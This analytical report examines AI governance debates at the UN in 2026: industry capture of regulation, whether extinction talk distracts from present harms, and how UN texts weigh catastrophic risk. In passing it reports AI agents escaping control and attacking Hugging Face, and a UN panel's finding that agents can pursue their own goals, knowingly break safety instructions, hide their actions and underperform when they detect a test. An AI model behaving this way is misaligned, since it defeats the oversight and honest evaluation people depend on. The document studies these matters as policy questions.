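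Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things. A delay can make a company lose much of its lead while doing little for everyone else, and only the company's loss bears on its motive. Losing six weeks is a real but bearable setback, which makes pure advertising a less likely explanation. OpenAI's pause in September is weaker evidence, because it followed another escape by the company's agents and any firm might have stopped after that.

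### Rules that shut out rivals

Economists call this suspicion "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. The bootleggers would be large AI companies that can afford lawyers, audits and licences.

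If this theory is right, large companies should ask for costly rules that also bind small firms, and the complaints should come from small firms. Altman did ask the US Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. But OpenAI wrote that month that developers below a significant capability threshold should need neither licences nor audits. SB 1047 also had a threshold, and large companies still fought it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), 17 AI policy experts described how they thought the industry influenced governments. They worried mainly about absent regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others, and evidently less about excessive rules. The study records expert opinion and does not measure what lobbying achieved.

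Other groups could also capture a regulator and use it against AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central regulator partly because frontier companies might control it, and partly because lawyers, doctors, universities and media businesses might use it to protect their jobs from AI.

Amodei's November proposals include mandatory testing, outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and a government power to block models that present an unacceptable risk. Testing and evaluators have fixed costs, which a rich company can bear more easily. A fourth proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, which would hurt the leading developer most.

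For developing countries, the more worrying part of Amodei's plan is how it treats other countries. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Export controls on chips hold back the Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic, often by giving models away. They can also restrict countries that pose no threat, as the American chip caps of 2025 would have done. Amodei may well be sincere about the security reasons, but a leading company is still proposing, as part of a safety plan, to restrict its rivals' access to hardware, which is close to what Pakistan means by gatekeeping.

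A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September accuses the companies of directly restraining competition. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four subscribers are suing on behalf of all paying customers. They say the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

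The plaintiffs' theory differs from the bootlegger's because a general slowdown among the leaders would give smaller rivals time to catch up, and the people complaining are customers. A verdict would not establish anyone's motives either, because sincere concern for safety is a poor defence in American antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for that reason. Senator Josh Hawley refused even to consider an exemption, because the companies could use it to collude. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, accepts the warning about AI but distrusts the companies giving it. He says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among these companies control its safety.

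### Liability for present harms

If companies were using distant dangers to put off present obligations, they would resist rules on the AI they already sell and cite those dangers as their reason. They have clearly resisted such rules. Documents that TIME published in 2023 show that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act, a category that carries duties on matters such as discrimination and human oversight. Altman had just toured world capitals asking for regulation of superintelligence when the documents came out.

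In 2025 the industry and its allies tried to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws, many of which deal with everyday harms such as deepfakes and biased hiring. Congress rejected the idea twice. Leading the Future still says it wants a "national regulatory framework", which NOTUS calls an industry euphemism for blocking state laws.

But AI companies seldom cited extinction risk when seeking relief from regulation. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from hundreds of state bills, mainly citing competition with China. Argentina's president offered AI companies limited liability while dismissing the case for regulation. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, called the 2025 Paris summit "captured by industry interests" because its agenda focused on economic promise and its main programme had no panel on discrimination or sustainability. Promises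 of growth seem to have protected companies from present obligations more than warnings of extinction have.

Safety could still become a better excuse for avoiding other regulation. Altman has welcomed a federal framework with "consistent" safety requirements. If Congress passed one that covered only catastrophic risks and cancelled the states' other AI laws, companies would trade the liability they face now for duties concerning a future disaster. The companies that warn of catastrophe do not agree on this either, since Anthropic donated to a group that opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws, at least without conditions.

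### A seat where rules are made

Company leaders have gained access to political leaders. When Britain held its AI Safety Summit in 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind posed with Guterres and several heads of government, while more than 100 organisations complained that the event was held behind closed doors. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, and 15 named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, more than named any other channel. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), civil society was well placed to shape AI regulation in late 2022, but governments gave way one by one as the large companies challenged it.

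*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a study by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, examined 100 news articles about the final talks on the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and it can't show what the rules would have been without the companies' influence. But it suggests that corporate capture has continued as summit agendas have moved from safety to growth.

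Companies did not need to predict disaster to be heard. The Security Council heard from Yann LeCun of Meta in 2024 and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face in 2026, and both spoke against alarm. France also invited the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, calls the risks overblown, and Trump phoned him during a podcast interview to agree. Roytburg reports that both Huang and Altman expected to attend the president's state dinner for Xi Jinping. These people all control important technology.

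The warning seems to give executives authority. At the Council on 23 September, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. A minister who relies on executives to describe the danger may also come to rely on them for the remedy. Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", but he also proposed standards for governments to adopt.

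The companies have gained little from their seat at the UN because their own government is against them. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he mocked those who fear AI as the same people who had warned about global warming. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control did not justify halting progress or creating new international bodies to restrain it, ABC News reports. He invited allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. He wanted countries to build their own ability to understand and use AI, according to Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

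The United States does accept some oversight outside the UN. Amodei writes that a White House accord recommends evaluators inside AI companies, and that the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. These arrangements keep decisions within the United States or between it and China, so most UN members have no part in them. A delegate who fears gatekeeping may have more reason to worry about this exclusion than about Altman's appearance at the Council.

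China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models. Chinese companies lead the world in open-source models, so he too was recommending something that would benefit his own side.

### Can a self-interested warning be true?

A claim from an interested party is weaker evidence than the same claim from a neutral one, but it is seldom evidence that the claim is false. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous. If the delegate believes companies would warn of the danger whether or not it was real, hearing the warning should leave the estimate at 10%. If the delegate believes companies would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not, the estimate should rise to 25%. These figures are illustrative, but the warning should lower the estimate only if the delegate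 believes companies are more likely to give it when AI is safe.

Critics who discount Amodei's warning because Anthropic gains from it should also discount Huang's reassurance, since Nvidia sells more chips when nobody slows down.

Tobacco regulation is a close precedent. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would help the best-known brand keep its lead. They may have been right about the company's motive, but cigarettes still cause cancer, and doctors established this without relying on Philip Morris.

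Only a few checks of that kind exist for AI. Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack from its own records. Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* that the UN's Scientific Panel then examined the incident and warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Much of what outsiders know about how unreleased models behave still comes from the companies, which decide what to disclose and when. A government that distrusts the companies therefore has more reason to want its own evaluators inside them.

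## Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

AlgorithmWatch told the UN in 2024 that talk of existential risk distracts from real problems, but it offered no evidence. Researchers have since published three experiments testing part of this claim, the distraction hypothesis, on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about an AI catastrophe did not consistently make readers less worried about present harms. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on officials, funders or diplomats, whose attention matters most to the critics at the UN.

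### Two claims in one

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of extinction causes people or institutions to pay less attention to present harms than they otherwise would. It could therefore be true even if attention to both subjects grew, as long as attention to present harms would have grown faster without talk of extinction.

Critics often apply the hypothesis to the public and to governments together. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, said in 2023 that talk of hypothetical existential risks distracts both the public and regulators from concrete harms, according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Either claim could be true without the other. A voter can worry about both extinction and biased software, but a parliamentary committee has limited time and may have to choose which to address.

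*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema by four AI researchers, suggests how talk of extinction might distract from other problems. People and institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so prominent subjects tend to become more prominent. The four were mainly worried that climate change, nuclear war and pandemics would lose attention. Their reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't establish which subjects would lose out. Talk of extinction might take time from matters unrelated to AI, or it might get more people interested in AI and so in its present harms.

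Calling something a distraction also implies that it deserves less attention than it gets. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after NASA officials scorned a warning from a contractor's engineers and the contractor's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

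Price wanted people to attend to both the risk of extinction from AI and its present harms. His rule is a good reason to consider the extinction warning, but it doesn't determine how much time a committee should divert from discussing a welfare algorithm that is already cutting off people's food.

### The argument, premise by premise

The most careful reconstruction of the popular argument comes from Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They are mostly philosophers, but Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. They set out two premises:

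1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, leads AI companies to frame debate around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues therefore ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Their answers are roughly these:

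| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the worry | Not necessarily, since the money could help with both kinds of problem |
| Executives dominate debate and seek self-regulation | Partly: academics and civil society also signed the extinction statement | Probably not; tobacco and energy executives dominated debates by playing risks down | It could |
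| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence: Google's chief executive publicly called his own product's biased images unacceptable | Doubtful; OpenAI staff alleged that the company stopped them from reporting risks to regulators | Yes, if companies also played down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not: California's governor signed bills on deepfakes | The evidence points the other way, since he vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

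Swoboda and colleagues also doubt the second premise, because attention is not always zero-sum. Someone who worries about a very large risk may look at the many ways it could come about, some of which involve existing harms. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias and abuse from training data is useful now but might do little to prevent extinction.

Their objections to the four effects are mostly good, but their point about ChatGPT also weakens their own case. They note that search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction spread, and that organisations working on present harms kept their funding. ChatGPT could have caused that too, by making everyone more interested in AI. The figures don't show how much attention present harms would have received without the extinction warning. Talk of extinction could also reduce concern about present harms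 in ways other than these four effects, such as by competing for experts' time or newspaper space.

Most of their political evidence comes from the United States and quickly became outdated. They cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Their most important remark for the UN is their concession that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. They think this was natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits discuss global warming and not habitat loss. Of the summit's four discussions of risk, three covered subjects related to catastrophe and one covered harms to democracy, human rights and equality.

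This division of labour works only if national governments deal with the harms at home. Someone whose police misuse facial recognition may be able to appeal only to an international body, so a UN that left such matters to governments would fail the people who need it most.

### The experiments

The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered all three experiments, filing their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later.

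One group of participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The experiments used three measures:

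- capability: how likely AI is to cause the problem or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood: how probable the outcome is within ten years;
- impact: how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might be mixing up likelihood and impact in their answers, so they asked about each separately in the second experiment and used all three measures in the third.

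The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, but their effects on ratings of immediate risks were less consistent. The table gives the change in average rating after people read the existential headlines, with the adjusted P-value in brackets.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
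| Capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Only one result, from Study 2, supports the distraction hypothesis. Readers' average rating fell by 0.42 points after they read about catastrophe, so they apparently thought that harms such as bias and lost jobs would matter somewhat less.

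A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by luck if the headlines had no effect. Before adjustment, the P-value for this result was below 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. But Study 2 tested 27 hypotheses, and even if all of them were false, researchers should expect one or two to pass that threshold by luck. Adjusting for this raised the P-value to 0.051, just above the threshold. That is hardly different from 0.049, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the result for that reason alone.

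The better reason for doubt is that Study 3 measured impact again and did not find the fall. The average rating rose by 0.11, with an unadjusted P-value of 0.45, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large almost half the time. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true effect in Study 3 between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. The headlines may therefore have distracted people slightly, but probably less than Study 2 suggested.

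The two results still differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the experiments differed in ways that might matter. People in Study 2 rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in Study 3 rated every statement. Study 3 also had no British participants, so it did not retest half of the population in which the fall appeared.

Hoes and Gilardi write in the article that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, a more accurate wording than their title. A post on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, went further, concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

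These findings call for more caution because participants saw a few headlines once, rather than hearing about extinction for three years. They could also give every risk a ten. If they had been given 100 points to divide among the risks, giving more to extinction would have left less for the others, as happens when a ministry sets its budget. The first two experiments did ask people to rank risks, but the article's main text does not report the results.

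As of December 2026, no other team appears to have repeated the experiments, and nobody seems to have run them in a developing country. The results might differ in a country where people hear less about AI's present harms.

### What people worry about

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and thought the immediate risks were more likely, whichever headlines they read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential risk means human extinction. Perhaps they were not picturing literal extinction, or the ten-point scale was too limited to show the difference.

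Other surveys also find that extinction is not most people's main worry about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites an American survey in which 34 per cent thought high-level AI might be harmful and 12 per cent feared a catastrophe. In a British survey from 2018, 29 per cent said they would avoid AI because it might take their job. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, which suggests that talk of extinction would be a poor way to distract the public.

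People can still agree that extinction matters when asked directly. In a 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The paper's own survey covered the audience at a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, whose estimates of the risk rose after the talk. It measured only views on existential risk, so it can't show whether concern about anything else fell.

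Specialists' worries also vary widely. Ananya Karanam of University College London and her colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most. Malicious use came first, with 10.6 per cent of answers, and misinformation and jobs were also near the top. Existential risk got 3.4 per cent, which Karanam calls a corrective to media hype. But the critics' main subjects, bias and privacy, got only 4.5 and 4.0 per cent. A further 4.0 per cent of answers mentioned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, a worry closely related to existential risk.

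*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of AI risk that most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth. These experts could evidently share the concerns of both camps.

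All these surveys predate the escapes of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. Each survey also measured opinion at only one point in time, so they can't show whether people would have worried more about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### What institutions pay attention to

The claim about institutions has been tested much less. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on treating AI as human, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) conclude that the Zurich experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but that questions about agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open.

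Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case that talk of extinction draws governments' agendas away from present harms, in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They see a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the subjects that leading governments discuss. Their main examples of these government discussions are Britain's 2023 summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, in which seven rich democracies drew up guidance for AI developers. They argue that both gave too much room to technical safety and speculative catastrophes because of private interests, geopolitics and the unequal distribution of power.

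A review of 167 papers, intended to show what governments were missing, sorted AI's risks and harms into 14 categories, at the level of individuals, society and the natural world. Some of these harms are easy to overlook even when nobody is talking about extinction. A company can measure the electricity it uses to train a model, but unfair treatment of the workers who label its data is usually hidden in the supply chain. One model may also underlie thousands of products, which makes it hard to trace a harm to its source. People who write about hypothetical catastrophes don't face these problems of evidence, because they can describe the whole scenario themselves.

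This is a good explanation of how an agenda could leave out documented harms. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues did not review government documents as they did the research, and relied on a few prominent cases instead. They also did not establish that talk of extinction caused the omission, since present harms might have received just as little time at a summit about economic growth.

The Paris summit of 2025 had less talk of catastrophe than the earlier British summit, but that alone did not get discrimination onto the main programme. EFF criticised the Paris summit for its focus on economic promise. The comparison is not a clean test, because many other things changed between the two summits, including the American government.

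A large study gives little support to the idea that extinction took over news coverage, one part of public debate. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news articles in 27 countries. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, well behind risks to society and to legal rights, and environmental risks came last. The count does not distinguish front-page warnings from passing mentions, and it leaves out news in other languages.

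In federal documents on AI, American officials have neglected both some present harms and at least one route to loss of control. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 of these documents from 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. System security, AI robustness and governance failures got more coverage than most social, economic and environmental risks, which fits the complaint by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues about technical safety. But the documents also rarely discussed the dangers of many AI agents interacting, and in July 2026 agents that coordinated with one another attacked Hugging Face.

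African governments have even less reason to blame talk of extinction for neglect of present harms. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* finds that their national AI strategies, like their speeches, concentrate on near-term risks. Kenya's strategy mentions data colonialism and the power of platforms, and Nigeria's includes a formal framework for assessing risk. The strategies of Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal focus much more on adopting AI and its economic opportunities. If anything is displacing safeguards in those four countries, hope for economic growth is a more likely cause than fear of extinction.

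Funding would be a better test than speeches, because money a foundation spends on one cause can't go to another. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group had been $0.57 million over five years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. So the warnings did not stop money from reaching such work in the United States, and the publicity may have helped. Nighat Dad's organisation in Pakistan still describes records like its own as unfunded, and nobody seems to have checked whether groups like hers lost money to research on extinction or never had much funding.

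## Has catastrophic risk displaced other matters on the UN's agenda?

Catastrophic risk has mostly not displaced other matters, judging by the texts of the General Assembly and the bodies it created. Since 2024 these texts have devoted more space to development and the AI divide than to catastrophic risk, and usually more to human rights as well. That began to change in September 2026, when the Scientific Panel devoted its first short brief to loss of control and the Security Council held a meeting on frontier AI. Developing countries have not received the money they asked for, but rich countries have spent so little on AI safety institutes that this spending can hardly explain the shortfall.

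### Counting the texts

The table counts each part of a text once, under its main subject, using the text's own divisions, such as the Panel's numbered findings or the Dialogue's themes. The two resolutions of 2024 and the Panel's brief each count as one part, classified by title. The concentration of AI in a few countries counts under the AI divide. Disinformation, child safety and human oversight count under human rights, because the UN usually groups them that way. A general reference to "safe" AI counts under "other" unless catastrophe or loss of control is prominent in that part.

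| Text | Parts counted | Development and AI divide | Human rights | Catastrophic risk or loss of control | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Title | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Title | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dialogue's mandate, August 2025 | 7 subjects | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | 15 findings and domains | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
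| Dialogue's themes, July 2026 | 4 themes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Co-Chairs' Summary, 8 September 2026 | 4 areas of convergence | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Panel's first brief, 21 September 2026 | Title | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Someone else might classify some parts differently. Counting every general safety item as catastrophic risk would bring that category level with development among the Dialogue's themes, but it would still be behind development in the mandate, the Panel's report and the Summary.

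The count has larger weaknesses. Headings don't show how strongly the drafters felt about each subject. Diplomats who need nearly 200 governments to agree also tend to leave out whatever a few of them dispute, and the United States disputes almost any UN role in controlling AI. The count also can't show what the UN would have written if nobody had warned about extinction. Still, if catastrophic risk had taken over the UN's agenda, it should be easy to find in these texts, and it mostly isn't in those from before September 2026.

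### The resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, 78/265, in March 2024. The United States drafted it, and *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 120 co-sponsors. The extinction statement had come out ten months earlier and the Bletchley Park summit had taken place four months earlier, so the drafters could have addressed catastrophic risk.

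The General Assembly chose to write its resolution about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The dangers it listed included wider digital divides, discrimination, damage to reliable information and violations of privacy. The closest it came to catastrophic risk was a reference to accidents and threats from malicious actors, and it did not mention extinction or loss of control. In the resolution's firmest passage, which rights organisations still cite, the Assembly told states not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The title therefore understates the place of human rights in the resolution.

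China drafted the other resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted that July. It is almost entirely about capacity-building, but it also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase Beijing can use against American controls on chips. China and the United States co-sponsored each other's resolutions, and neither is binding.

Both resolutions exclude military AI, which the Assembly handles separately. Including its resolutions on autonomous weapons in the count would add material about killing, but mainly about killing in war rather than about AI that escapes its developers' control.

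In September 2024 the advisory body that AlgorithmWatch had criticised published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The advisers had compared seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, and they complained near the start of the report that "whole parts of the world have been left out" of talks on governing AI.

### The Panel's report

Resolution 79/325, which created the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, requires the Panel to assess opportunities as well as risks and confines both bodies to non-military matters. The Panel has read this limit strictly, and considers even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military. The Assembly has therefore deliberately kept some catastrophic risks off the Panel's agenda.

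The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. Four of its eight main findings concern development or the AI divide:

- only a handful of companies and countries have trained frontier models;
- AI's inputs and results are unevenly spread across countries and languages;
- the divide is about the capacity to influence AI as well as access to it;
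- AI is useful only where skills, institutions and infrastructure support it.

Two more findings cover human rights and the erosion of a shared sense of reality, and another covers the difficulty of measuring AI's abilities. None of the eight findings is about extinction, though the remaining finding, on AI agents, lists loss of control first among nine points. The other points include cybersecurity, faster science and technical standards for agents.

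The Panel nonetheless wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also discussed deception under the heading of measurement, because a model that can detect a test may perform below its actual ability during it. The count of two parts out of fifteen may therefore be slightly low. However, one of those two parts covers cyberattacks, electronic waste and critical minerals as well as loss of control.

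Some passages address both AI safety and the AI divide, an overlap that a table with one column per subject hides. The Panel suggested that countries build national and regional AI safety institutes as one way to narrow the divide. It also reported that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data.

Summaries of the report emphasised different points. The UN's press release opened with the warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Indian newspaper Business Standard (2026) quoted co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, by the Nigerian organisation Media Rights Agenda, led with the point that countries will not share AI's benefits fairly unless governments invest. A minister who reads only summaries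 that emphasise risk may think the UN is preoccupied with catastrophe, even though most of the report is about other things.

### The Panel's first brief

The best evidence of displacement inside the Assembly's own bodies is the topic of the Panel's first thematic brief. The Panel can publish these short briefs in addition to its yearly reports. In July it said it planned some on pressing issues as they arose, such as the environment, child safety, and whether AI regulation works. The first was instead about the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and what the attack meant for human control.

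The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the brief on 21 September in an "advance unedited version" as leaders were arriving in New York, evidently so that they would see it. In its accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said researchers had long feared what would happen if an AI system had the wrong goal, could pursue it and faced nothing in its surroundings to stop it. He said a real system had met all three conditions over the summer.

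The Panel's conclusions were more cautious than the title. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It said the immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done.

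In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to the brief's choice of case, framing and proposed solution, and to the Panel's own lack of openness. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN's earlier advisory body. They argued that the Panel treated the attack mainly as a fault in the model, when it was also a failure of oversight by a company. In their view, this presents corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and pushes aside the existing remedy of holding the company liable.

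They have a point about liability. The Panel cannot prescribe policy, but it can still discuss who should answer for an agent's actions. It did so in its July report, saying that liability rules should take account of who has operational control. The disagreement over framing is smaller than the title of their article suggests. A company can be negligent and still have built an agent that pursues the wrong goal, and the Panel did blame poor security practice.

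It is hard to see how the Panel could have ignored the attack. It had promised to respond to events, and this was the biggest event in its field since its appointment. But the same reasoning will often favour dramatic incidents over slow harms. When a welfare system wrongly cuts off families over several years, there is no single week in which a brief about it seems urgent. Outsiders cannot tell whether the September brief delayed the Panel's work on children or the environment, because the Panel has not said.

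### The Dialogue

The Assembly's resolution gives the Dialogue a purpose that could almost have come from the G77. Governments are to discuss AI "with a view to" helping achieve the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides between and within countries, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Safety is not part of that purpose. It appears in the list of seven subjects for discussion:

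- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- gaps in capacity, including access to high-performance computing;
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- compatibility between different countries' approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

According to the United Nations, the organisers grouped the topics into four themes for Geneva, one of which, "bridging AI divides", covered capacity gaps and open models. Catastrophic risk had no theme of its own, but delegates could raise it under safety or human oversight.

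The timetable suggests the same. On the opening morning the Panel presented its report for an hour. Governments and other participants then debated in plenary for three hours, under a title about "harnessing the benefits of AI for all". Two-hour sessions on AI's implications and on AI divides followed in the afternoon, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They ran at the same time, although the G77 had asked the organisers to avoid this.

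CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries, perhaps because it counted people who registered but did not come. By either count, far more developing countries took part than at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed the declaration.

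The co-chairs released an 18-page Summary on 8 September. They saw agreement emerging in four areas, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI holds promise for sustainable development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so sustained investment is essential.
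3. Governments must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and the protection of children in particular.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to work together.

The co-chairs' list does not include loss of control, but they were reporting points of agreement, so participants may still have discussed it. The protection of children stood out, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), though few governments would want to be seen disagreeing on that subject.

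Rights organisations did not get everything they wanted from the Summary either. The civil-society coalitions that reviewed the Dialogue had asked the co-chairs to include bans, including on mass surveillance and on AI that worsens biological threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four areas of agreement contains a ban. Neither the opponents of mass surveillance nor the people who fear an engineered pandemic got the bans they sought, probably because many governments do not want to give up technology.

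### The Security Council

Catastrophic risk has received much more attention in the Security Council, where frontier AI had its own ministerial meeting on 23 September 2026. The Council has never given the AI divide comparable treatment. In the General Assembly the same week, leaders mentioned AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. They raised questions of control together with accountability and fair access.

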